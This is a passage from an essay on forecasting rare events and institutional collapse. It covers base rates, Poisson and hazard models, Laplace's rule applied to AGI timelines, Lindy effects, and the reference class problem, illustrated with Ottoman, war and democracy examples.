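In 1811 the conservative writer Joseph de Maistre warned that sudden freedom would intoxicate Russians. He wrote that the state would probably fall apart at once if an "academic Pugachev" then appeared, meaning an educated successor to Yemelyan Pugachev, who had led a huge peasant revolt in the 1770s. In *A skipped century*, Luks (2026) identifies the "academic Pugachev" with Lenin, who took power 106 years later, and considers the prediction essentially confirmed.

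Treating de Maistre's warning as a successful forecast of 1917 seems generous. He said what would happen if a certain kind of leader appeared, but not when or whether one would. No date could have proved him wrong, so it is hard to call him either right or a century early. He did identify a mechanism that contributed to the collapse, and a forecaster can learn from that.

Some observers saw Russia as fragile, but others in the same half-century were just as confident that it would dominate Europe. In 1850 the scholar Jakob Philipp Fallmerayer contrasted an exhausted West with a rising Russian people. After Russia's defeat in Crimea in 1855, Alexis de Tocqueville thought the setback would not slow its rise. Luks argues that Russia instead lost power for decades, largely because of its internal divisions, and that such predictions seemed justified only after the Second World War.

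Reform also had mixed effects. In Russia, Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 and created independent courts in 1864, but radical opponents became more determined to destroy the regime, and one group assassinated him in 1881. Ottoman reforms, by contrast, strengthened the treasury, so a forecaster can't assume that reform will save an old regime or bring it down. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin also applied their argument about legitimacy to Russia, where rulers at first blocked industrialization and later accepted it.

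Nicholas I expected the Ottoman Empire to collapse far sooner than it did. Lenin made the opposite error, even about a revolution he was working for. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, and the Tsar abdicated less than two months later.

### A famous survivor is not a typical case

The Ottoman Empire survived for a long time despite visible weakness, which is a good reason not to treat such weakness as a sign that an institution will soon collapse. But survivorship bias makes the case poor evidence that any particular weak institution will last, since people remember the "sick man of Europe" because it survived so long.

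Poland, like the Ottoman Empire, was a large state with little central revenue, but its neighbours agreed on how to divide it. Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of it in 1772 and had taken the rest by 1795. The Ottomans' neighbours never reached such an agreement in peacetime.

Karaman and Pamuk's comparison offers a slightly fairer sample, because they chose its ten states to study taxation, not survival. Three of the ten, Poland, the Dutch Republic and Venice, lost their independence between 1795 and 1797. The Dutch and the Venetians had collected far more revenue per person than the Ottomans. A forecaster in 1790 who expected states with high revenue per person to survive and those with low revenue to fall would have been right about Poland but wrong about Venice, the Dutch Republic and the Ottoman Empire.

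## Turning rare events and long lifespans into probabilities

Forecasters can turn records of how often upheavals happen and how long states last into probabilities, even when they can't tell from a state's condition whether it will soon fall. Every such conversion relies on an assumption about how the past cases arose, and different assumptions can produce quite different forecasts from the same record.

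### Catastrophes at a constant rate

The simplest assumption is that events happen independently of each other at a constant average rate. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If the rate is λ events a year, the probability of at least one event in the next t years is

P = 1 − exp(−λt).

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated such a rate in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population in under ten years, a rate of about 0.02 a year. Over 25 years λt is 0.5, so the probability of at least one more is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. Multiplying the rate by the number of years would give 50%. Over a century it would give an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 86%. The two methods nearly agree for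 rarer events. Steinhardt estimates that catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity occur at a rate of 0.002 a year, and both methods give a probability of about 5% over 25 years.

Eleven events are a small sample. A process that averages between 5.5 and nearly 20 such catastrophes in five centuries could plausibly have produced 11 by chance. The probability for the next 25 years could therefore be from about 23% to 61%, even if every assumption holds.

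Some of the assumptions probably don't hold. In Steinhardt's wider list of events that killed at least 0.1% of people, the count jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of disaster. He suspects that better records explain much of this, since famines should have become rarer as farming improved. He found no significant variation between decades from 1500 to 1900, but there have been far fewer catastrophes since about 1960. One could therefore reasonably argue for a current rate well below 2% a year.

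Catastrophes also cause each other. Famine had weakened many Europeans before the Black Death arrived, and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China grew out of unrest over famine, then killed many people through hunger and disease. Because such events come in clusters, with longer quiet periods between them, the Poisson formula overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe and understates the chance of several together, for a given average rate.

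### Wars and unreliable averages

Steinhardt also found that among catastrophes that killed at least 1% of people, those ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common. If that pattern holds for even deadlier catastrophes, those that kill 10% to 100% of humanity will cause as many deaths in the long run as those that kill 1% to 10%, but five centuries of history would contain only about one of them. The average toll in the historical record therefore depends heavily on whether one occurred in that period.

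Wars vary in size even more. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. He describes the results again in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a Poisson process. For the 51 wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fitted a power law, in which the probability that a war kills at least x people is proportional to

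x^(−0.53).

A war ten times as large is then about 30% as common. With an exponent this close to zero, the theoretical average size is infinite, so the observed average does not converge as more wars are added. To show how strange such distributions are, Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. In the real data, three-quarters of the wars killed fewer than 26,625 soldiers each. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, which adds 175,000 to the average for all 95 wars. An average calculated in 1913 would have been a poor guide to the size of the next war.

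A forecaster can avoid averages by estimating the probability of a war above a given size. The record contains 51 wars of more than 7,000 deaths in 181 years, or 0.28 a year. The Second World War was about 2,356 times as large as that threshold. With the fitted exponent of 0.53, 2,356^(−0.53) is 0.016, so about 1.6% of these wars should be at least as large. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0046 such wars a year, which the Poisson formula converts to a 37% chance of at least one in a century. Clauset gets 43% because he averages over many versions of the model, each fitted to a different resample of the data. Moving the exponent up or down by its standard error of 0.07 changes the simple estimate to 23% or 55%.

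These figures assume that the risk is the same as it was in 1823, and many scholars think it has fallen. From 1914 to 1939, a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 2.7 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, only five began, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset tested whether this "long peace" could be luck by keeping the dates of all the wars and repeatedly drawing their sizes at random from the historical list. In 62% of the simulated histories, some period of 64 years was at least as peaceful. This test is lenient because the peaceful period could come at any time. For 64 years chosen in advance, the Poisson probability of five or fewer large wars is about 15% at the overall rate of 24 in 181 years, which is still too high to rule out luck.

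The postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Large wars are so rare that the test would probably miss even a substantial improvement, so the result doesn't show that the danger is unchanged. Clauset accepts that a change may have happened and argues only that it can't have been dramatic. The count of wars can't yet settle whether nuclear deterrence or trade has made large wars less likely, so people who think so have to rely on evidence about those causes.

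### When nothing has happened yet

Dividing events by years fails when there have been no events. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a forecaster should not conclude that the risk is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a solution two centuries ago, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown probability of success, and assumed that before any evidence every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

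(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If there have been no successes in n trials, the probability of at least one in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1). No country used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so the rule gives a probability of 20/101, or about 20%, that one will in the following 20 years. The rule makes little difference when there have been many events, and raises the yearly rate of Steinhardt's 11 catastrophes only from about 2.1% to 2.3%.

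Laplace's rule performs badly at the start of a record because it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI, here software as able and as cheap as people at virtually any cognitive task). Researchers founded the field in 1956 and had not built AGI by the end of 2020. Those 64 years of failure give a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Counting trials in months instead of years would have raised that to 99%, even though the choice of unit is arbitrary.

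Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he writes as 1/N. After n failed years the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v is a number that represents how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. A larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly as failures accumulate. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, which makes the probability of success within the next m years m / (N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 as well gives Laplace's rule again.

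He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting probability that uses general knowledge about how long ambitious research takes but no evidence about how close researchers are to finishing. He used comparisons such as the roughly 1-in-170 yearly chance that mathematicians settle a notable open conjecture to judge that N should be between 100 and 1,000, and he favoured 300. With N = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

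The starting year for counting failures can matter a great deal. Davidson considered 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable; 1956, when the field began; 1945, when engineers built the first digital computer; and about 1650, when philosophers first tried to reduce reasoning to symbols. Someone might even choose 5000 BC, because people have always tried to save themselves work. The table gives the resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

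| Chance of success in the first year | From 2000 | From 1956 | From 1945 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 17% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Under Laplace's rule, moving the start from 2000 to 1956 more than halves the estimate. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the same move barely changes it, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from 44 more years of failure. Starting in 5000 BC still lowers every estimate to 0.2%, but only because a year in ancient Egypt counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 modern years, and the 1/300 estimate with the 5000 BC start rose to 3.1%.

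Years are also a crude measure of effort. When Davidson measured effort by the work of AI researchers instead, his central estimate was 8%, and when he measured it by the computing power used to develop AI systems, it was 15%. Both were growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain an unusually large number of "trials", which raised the estimates. After weighing all these versions, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

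A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a 2022 explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, objected that AGI has no clear first trial, so assigning a probability to that trial makes no sense. Davidson argues that the formula is a reasonable way to spread probability over the amounts of effort AGI might take, and that the answer depends mainly on the inputs. He doesn't claim that research literally consists of repeated independent attempts.

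A more serious problem is that Davidson's method leaves out evidence about how capable AI systems are. In 2021 he thought its near-term probabilities were too high, since AI systems were still far from AGI. If no system built by the end of 2026 counts as AGI, the calendar version with N = 300 gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, probability of AGI in the following ten years, however much or little AI has advanced since 2021. A forecaster can use this figure as a starting point but has to adjust it for what AI systems can now do.

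### How the risk of ending changes with age

For institutions, forecasters ask how much longer something will last. The hazard rate is the probability per year that something which still exists comes to an end. Let S(t) be the share of institutions that last at least t years. If an institution is already T years old, its chance of lasting another t years is

S(T + t) / S(T),

the share that reach the later age divided by the share that reach the present one.

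If the hazard is constant at λ, S(t) is exp(−λt), and an institution of any age has the same chance, exp(−λt), of lasting another t years. Radioactive atoms follow this pattern, and the reigns of Chinese emperors apparently did too. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with half of the emperors still on the throne losing it in every ten years.

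Empires may follow the same pattern, with a risk of collapse that doesn't depend on their age. Arbesman (2011) fitted a constant hazard of 0.46 per century to 41 empires from 3000 BCE to 600 CE, which implies a mean lifespan of about 220 years. Two curves with more parameters fitted slightly better, but he preferred the single-parameter model. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, also found a constant hazard among 168 empires, with a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210.

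*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) analysed 324 premodern states and found that their risk of ending rises over the first two centuries and then levels off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports the same pattern in a second database of 291 societies. The risk seems to rise much more slowly with age for states than for people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to WSU's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

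Ciliberti found no significant departure from a constant hazard in his larger sample, but he notes that this doesn't prove the hazard is constant. A hazard that rises for 200 years and then stays flat would produce lifespans that look fairly similar. Researchers also count states and their endings differently. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Luke Kemp warns in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) that the dates in his list, which Scheffer and colleagues used, are rough. Some mark the collapse of a whole society, and others only a change of ruling family. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the list, has also recorded a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

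### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

In 1969 the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of the wall's existence. If so, it would last between a third as long again and three times as long again, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In general, his argument gives something of age T a probability of

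T / (T + t)

of lasting at least t more years. The median further life is therefore equal to the present age.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, showed that Gott's rule can be badly wrong. For example, it implies that a woman turning 50 has a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves argued that learning something's age only rules out shorter lifespans, so the forecaster should keep their earlier expectations about longer ones, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This again gives S(T + t)/S(T). It equals Gott's formula only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, meaning that half of the survivors disappear each time their age doubles.

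Empires don't seem to follow that rule very closely. Half of Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted at least 210 years. If the share of survivors had then fallen in proportion to 1/t, about 18 would have lasted a thousand years. A constant hazard predicts about six, which seems closer, since the fifth-longest lasted only just over a millennium. But two of his entries lasted about 2,000 years, and a constant hazard would make even one such case unlikely.

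The wider tendency for older things to have longer futures is called the Lindy effect. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it can arise even if nothing becomes more robust with age. Suppose half of all new empires are fragile, with a hazard of 2% a year, and half are solid, with a hazard of 0.2%. The average hazard at the start is 1.1%. After a century, 14% of the fragile empires and 82% of the solid ones remain, so the average hazard among survivors is about 0.46%. No empire has become safer, but someone who can't tell the two kinds apart should expect an old empire to last longer from now than a new one.

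Ord then considers a forecaster who knows only that the hazard is constant and that it lies somewhere between zero and a maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging over those values gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows. This is the shape that Gott's formula requires. The effect survives even if the hazard rises in proportion to age, as long as the forecaster doesn't know how steeply, though it is then weaker. It disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people. It also fades if the forecaster can be sure that the hazard is above some minimum.

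The choice between a constant hazard and the Lindy rule therefore depends partly on what the forecaster knows. Applying Arbesman's 0.46 per century to a particular empire assumes that all empires are equally fragile and that the forecaster knows how fragile they are. The Lindy rule assumes that the forecaster knows almost nothing about how long empires last, even though lists of dozens of them exist. Neither assumption seems quite right, and a sensible estimate for an old empire probably lies between the two methods' results.

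### The Ottoman Empire as seen in 1853

Nicholas I called the Ottoman Empire a sick man in 1853, when it was about 554 years old, counting from its traditional founding date of 1299, and 69 years from its end. The table shows what each model would have implied at that point. The rising hazard is an invented curve loosely based on Scheffer and colleagues' result. It climbs steadily from zero to 0.8% a year at age 200 and then stays constant, giving new states a mean lifespan of about 214 years.

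| Model | Ends within 5 years | Lasts at least 69 more years | Median further life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean life of 220 years | 2.2% | 73% | 152 years |
| Constant hazard, mean life of 298 years | 1.7% | 79% | 207 years |
| Rising hazard, flat after age 200 | 3.9% | 58% | 87 years |
| Lindy rule, T/(T + t) | 0.9% | 89% | 554 years |

The two main calculations are exp(−69/220) = 0.73 and 554/(554 + 69) = 0.89. The models give different long-run probabilities, but all of them give a low probability of collapse within five years. Using any of them to correct the Tsar would have required no knowledge of Ottoman finances or Russian ambitions.

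The Lindy figure depends on treating the empire of 1853 as the same institution that existed in 1299. Counting the empire's age from the conquest of Constantinople in 1453 lowers the figure to 400/469, or 85%, and counting from 1839, when the reforms that remade the Ottoman state began, lowers it to 14/83, or 17%. Under a constant hazard, the probability is 73% regardless of the start date.

The Lindy rule gave the highest probability to the empire's survival, but the evidence favors it over the constant hazard with a 220-year mean only if the empire's end is left out. Suppose a forecaster in 1853 had thought the two equally credible. Learning only that the empire still existed 69 years later would have raised the Lindy rule's credibility to 0.89/(0.89 + 0.73), or 55%. Learning that the empire then ended would have lowered it to about 30%, because an end in that particular year had a probability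 of 1/220 under the constant hazard and only 1/623 under the Lindy rule.

Neither change is large. An event is likely under both a model that gives it a 73% chance and one that gives it an 89% chance, so seeing it happen once is weak evidence for one over the other. Distinguishing them reliably would take around fifty empires, all observed at the same age. But if Ciliberti's curve is right, only about 26 of his 168 empires reached the age of 554.

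### When conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the process that produced the historical record will continue unchanged. Steinhardt's wider list contains nine famines from the first half of the twentieth century. Someone who used that rate in 1950 would have expected about nine more by 2000, and the Poisson formula would have given roughly a 0.1% chance of at most one. There was one, in China from 1959 to 1961. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage plausibly explain the lower rate.

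Conditions can also change a great deal without affecting the rate. The number of states has risen almost tenfold since the early nineteenth century and weapons have changed enormously, yet Clauset's record of wars is consistent with a single unchanging process. So the fact that the world has changed is not enough to justify using a different rate. Steinhardt makes a similar argument about technology. People have invented many technologies, and none has directly caused a catastrophe by his definition, so a new one is not in itself a reason to expect a much higher rate. He looks for features that past causes of catastrophe shared, such as a disease's ability to copy itself or an army's ability to coordinate in pursuit of power. He thinks AI could have both, which would be a reason to go above the historical rate, though it would not establish how far above.

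Historical records usually accumulate too slowly to show that a rate has changed. Clauset's test needs another century or more of data. Forecasters therefore have to look for changes in the causes. From November 1914, for example, the Ottoman Empire was at war with the powers whose rivalry had protected it. An annual hazard of 0.45%, taken from empires in general, would still have implied a 98% chance of it lasting another five years.

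## Choosing between historical comparisons and correcting their biases

In November 1914, one forecaster could have grouped the Ottoman Empire with empires in general and given it a 98% chance of lasting another five years. Another could have grouped it with states fighting several great powers at once and given it a much lower chance. Both would have described the empire accurately. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome is more common in some than in others.

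### Why no class is simply the right one

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. He imagined John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), and asked how likely he was to reach sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups, fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with consumption, that have very different chances of living that long.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every account of probability that tells people what to expect, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who defines probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then she has no reason to prefer a doctor's estimate to a gambler's hunch. If she adds that beliefs should match known frequencies, she has to choose a reference class for those frequencies.

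Hájek solves part of the problem by treating every probability as conditional, written P(outcome | class). Smith's chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and his chance given that he has consumption are then different quantities, and both can be correct. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell Smith which one to use when he decides whether to buy an annuity. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that redefining probability doesn't help, because the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain a belief about a single case.

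The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a case can belong to two narrow classes with different rates. Suppose that 70 out of 100 old states survived a crisis, and 30 out of 100 heavily indebted states did. Ten states were both old and indebted, and nobody recorded their results separately. Their survival rate could be anything from 0% to 100% without changing either total, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the records about the next old, indebted state.

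Insurers can manage this problem because they make thousands of predictions and can see which way of grouping customers works best, but a forecaster of transformative AI has only one case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that although making many predictions at once mitigates the problem, statistical tools alone can't solve it for an individual case.

### Hanson's growth transitions and Yudkowsky's objection

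The best-known dispute over reference classes for AI began in June 2008. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Robin Hanson grouped the arrival of intelligent machines with the earlier jumps in economic growth that he had modelled in 2000. He now thought each jump had made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so another of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between three weeks and three months. On his blog, he warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception to the outside view.

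The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the next day with an invented dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). It draws on Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates argues that the living must come from the dead because waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato defends this argument as an outside view. Whenever his opponent points out a difference between death and sleep, Plato compares him to a software manager who insists that his project is unlike all the ones that finished late. The opponent then asks why life should resemble sleep instead of a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Plato can only reply that the resemblance to sleep is self-evident.

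In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works well for tasks that many people have attempted under similar conditions. He cites an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week early, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early. He compares such cases to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Engineers can instead predict how a new spacecraft will behave from a precise understanding of its parts. He expects neither method to work well for a process that is new, poorly understood and different in its internal structure. He still prefers arguing about causes, because people can look for evidence to

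resolve a disagreement about causes but not one about which reference class is "self-evident".

Hanson replied that people neglect outside views and should give them as much attention as inside views, but that he had never claimed outside views are always better. He saw no sharp boundary beyond which comparisons become useless. He argued that comparing two things requires an abstraction that covers both, and that social scientists have many good abstractions that don't describe a system's inner workings. Yudkowsky listed features that he thought made the comparison invalid, including machines' ability to think at the speed of transistors and redesign themselves. Hanson answered that economies had always grown partly by getting better at improving themselves, so the historical record already included some self-improvement.

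I think Hanson is right that historical comparisons become less useful gradually as the cases become less alike. But nobody can test whether "a jump in growth" is the abstraction that matters, because there have been so few growth transitions. One reader compared Hanson's argument to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from a decline over the last four winners. That is unfair, since growth rates have economic causes, but it does identify the argument's weak point, because a pattern in four cases is persuasive only if something explains why it should continue.

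### Reference class tennis

In January 2010, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong known as taw used the outside view to reach the opposite conclusion. Taw grouped belief in a "singularity", a sudden transformation caused by superhuman AI, with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world. Taw claimed that such beliefs had a success rate of 0% and concluded that the chance of a singularity was negligible.

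Yudkowsky responded with his own reference class, consisting of the origin of life and the start of deliberate human design. Both times, a forecast that things would continue much as before would have been badly wrong. He offered this class mainly to show how easy it is to construct one, and called the exchange "reference class tennis". If AI transforms the world suddenly, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If growth speeds up across the whole economy, they'll say it resembled the adoption of farming, and if nothing happens, they'll compare it to a failed prophecy.

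Taw's best argument for using even a poor reference class was that people do worse when they reason from details. The evidence for this comes largely from homework, shopping and construction, where the reference classes are good, so it doesn't show that a poor class is better than careful reasoning. Taw also had no list of predictions from which to calculate the 0% success rate for promises of a new world. People stop thinking of vaccines or mass production as such promises once they have them, so the class tends to leave out its successes.

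Some readers objected that forecasts of an unchanged future had failed too. That doesn't support forecasts of a singularity, because the world can change enormously without one. I think a better reply is that resembling a failed prophecy is a reason to lower an estimate once, but not again for each further resemblance. Hanson also defended his own use of history, saying that his case rested on more than one projection and that the inside and outside views were ends of a continuum.

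### Kokotajlo's list

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed dropping the term "outside view" because people were using it for so many methods. From memories of hundreds of conversations, he listed things people called an outside view: reference classes, trend extrapolation, averages of several methods, corrections for bias, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea was too weird to be true. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list of things people called an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes.

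He complained that evidence for one method gave undeserved credibility to the others. Forecasting research supports counting outcomes in a good class of similar cases, but someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" may only mean that it sounds like science fiction. He also objected to averaging outside-view and inside-view estimates with weights chosen by intuition, because he said forecasting tournaments had not shown this to work.

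A critical reviewer replied that people misuse "truth" and "capitalism" too, and that asking what someone means would be enough. Another reader still found the terms useful for distinguishing between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his stronger version. The dispute matters little for a written forecast, since the forecaster can name the method.

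### How the choice of class changes a forecast about democracy

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) asks whether democracy will still be common in a thousand years if people still exist and govern themselves. He notes that states have existed for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about the last two hundred. A reader asked why the reference class should be states, when humans lived without them for far longer.

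| Class | Record | Usual form of government |
|---|---|---|
| All human societies | If foragers decided together, as the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues, this was the norm until about 12,000 years ago, or for 96% of 300,000 years | Shared decisions |
| All states | Democracy was common for about 200 of 5,000 years, or 4% | Dictatorship |
| Industrial states | Most of the richest are now democracies, but the record covers only two centuries and includes Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union | Democracy |

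Extending the class from states to all societies, or narrowing it to industrial states, reverses the forecast. A later review of evidence from 34 world regions found that many peoples who didn't farm lived in large, settled and unequal groups, so Boehm's figure may be too high. But better data would help only a little, because even a perfect count of forager societies wouldn't show whether they belong in the same class as modern Germany.

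A forecaster could also use the class of social trends that had already lasted two centuries. European witch-hunting grew and almost vanished in about that time, while Christianity and Islam still exist. When a reader suggested compiling a proper list of such trends, Garfinkel welcomed the idea but suspected that historians had written less about the short-lived ones.

To choose between the classes, we need to know why democracy spread. Garfinkel draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which landowners resisted democracy because voters could easily divide up their estates. Factory owners had less reason to resist, because factories are hard to divide and because urban crowds and mass armies could threaten a government that refused them the vote. If this theory is right, industrial states are the best class for as long as rulers depend on workers and soldiers.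 Widespread automation could end that dependence, which would make the older record of dictatorship more relevant.

Garfinkel first gave an 80% probability that a substantially smaller share of people would live under democracy in a thousand years. After readers' comments he lowered it to 65%, a number he called mostly made up. He also thought automation might help democracy by making everyone so rich that elites would have less to fear from redistribution. I find the explanation more useful than the number because it suggests watching whether governments still need their citizens' labour.

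### Biases in the choice of cases

Even a sensible reference class can suffer from survivorship bias, which is hard to notice because nothing in the list shows that the failures are missing. The 15 technologies that Comin and Hobijn studied all spread widely, and passenger airships, for example, are not among them. Their data therefore show how long successful technologies took to spread, but not how likely an invention is to succeed. Suppose that half of successful technologies reach a given country within 35 years, but only 40% of comparable inventions succeed at all. The chance that a new invention reaches that country within 35 years is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, instead of 50%. A list with no failures is a warning sign of this bias. The forecaster can correct for it by starting from a list made when the inventions were new, such as all the patents granted in one year, and following every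 item on it.

A list can include failures and still consist only of famous cases. The crisis of July 1914 is famous because it led to a world war. The great powers also confronted each other over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912, without a general war. If most readers could name every case on a list, it probably leaves out the dull ones. A better list would use a rule that doesn't mention the outcome, such as "one great power threatened another with force", and include every crisis that meets it.

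Choosing a reference class after seeing the outcomes can distort a forecast even if every count is accurate. In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky warned that people recall successful or failed predictions depending on what they want to prove. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a forecaster looks at ten separate classes of eight cases each. There is a 79% chance that in at least one class, the event happened in at most two of the eight cases. Reporting only that class would make the event look rare. Readers should be suspicious of a definition with an odd condition that excludes one or two awkward cases. Forecasters can guard against this bias by writing down their definitions before looking at the outcomes and reporting every class they tried.

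Cases may also have influenced each other. In 1889 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in several hundred societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied the customs from a common source. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. The countries that gave women the vote between 1915 and 1920 were watching each other, so they are not independent tests of what causes reform. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much information as

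n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With twelve countries and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Clusters of dates or neighbouring countries suggest that this has happened. A simple correction is to count waves of reform instead of countries.

With few cases, one addition or removal can change the whole result, so it is worth recalculating the frequency with each case left out in turn. The forecaster can then pull the result towards a broader class. If s of n cases in the narrow class had the outcome and the frequency in the broad class is m, the combined estimate is

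(s + km) / (n + k),

where k is the number of cases that the broad class should count for. Suppose three of four close comparisons ended in upheaval, but only 20% of a broader class did. With k set to 10, the estimate is (3 + 2) / 14, or 36%. As the narrow class grows, the broad class matters less. The choice of k is a judgement about how similar the two classes are, and it should come before the calculation.

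Conditions can also change after a long and reliable record. When Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor, he was describing a pattern that had held in England for centuries. England's population more than tripled in the nineteenth century, yet real wages rose, because productivity in farming and industry was growing faster than the population. Earlier periods of such growth had not lasted long. Recent cases that differ from older ones are a warning sign that conditions may have changed. If the cause behind the record no longer operates, the forecaster should drop the older cases or give them less weight, even if very few cases remain.

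### What experts think could have happened

Anyone who counts past outcomes records each one as a yes or a no, as if it had been inevitable. The war of 1914 counts as one war, although it might not have happened, and it is hard to judge how likely it was now that we know it did. In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

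In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists to judge claims about how history might have turned out differently. One claim was that Europe would have avoided war in August 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken the wrong turn in Sarajevo that gave the assassins a second chance. Experts who liked simple, general theories of politics were more likely to reject such claims when they contradicted a theory the experts held. These experts tended to deny that a different turn would have mattered, since they thought something else would soon have started the war.

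Tetlock and Lebow also ran an experiment in which experts on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 estimated, for successive points in the crisis, the probability that it would end peacefully and the probability that it would end violently. Some had to divide the violent endings into kinds, such as local or wider fighting and conventional or nuclear war. These experts gave the violent endings a higher total probability than the others did, and their probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than 100%. Another experiment, on the rise of the West to world dominance, produced a similar effect.

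These results show two opposite errors. A theory can make what happened look inevitable, and imagining alternatives in detail can make them look too likely. Suppose an expert gives peace an 85% chance in 1962 and violence 15%, but then gives four kinds of violence 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%. These four add up to 30%, which brings the total with peace to 115%. Scaling the figures to total 100% gives peace 74% and violence 26%. Neither estimate of violence is clearly right, so it would be reasonable to report a range of 15% to 26%.

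This uncertainty affects every base rate built on a few dramatic events. If three Cold War crises had each carried a one-in-five chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all three would still have been 51%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the crises were safe. Likewise, the war of 1914 may have been unlikely despite the alliances and arms race that preceded it.

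### A way to choose and weight classes

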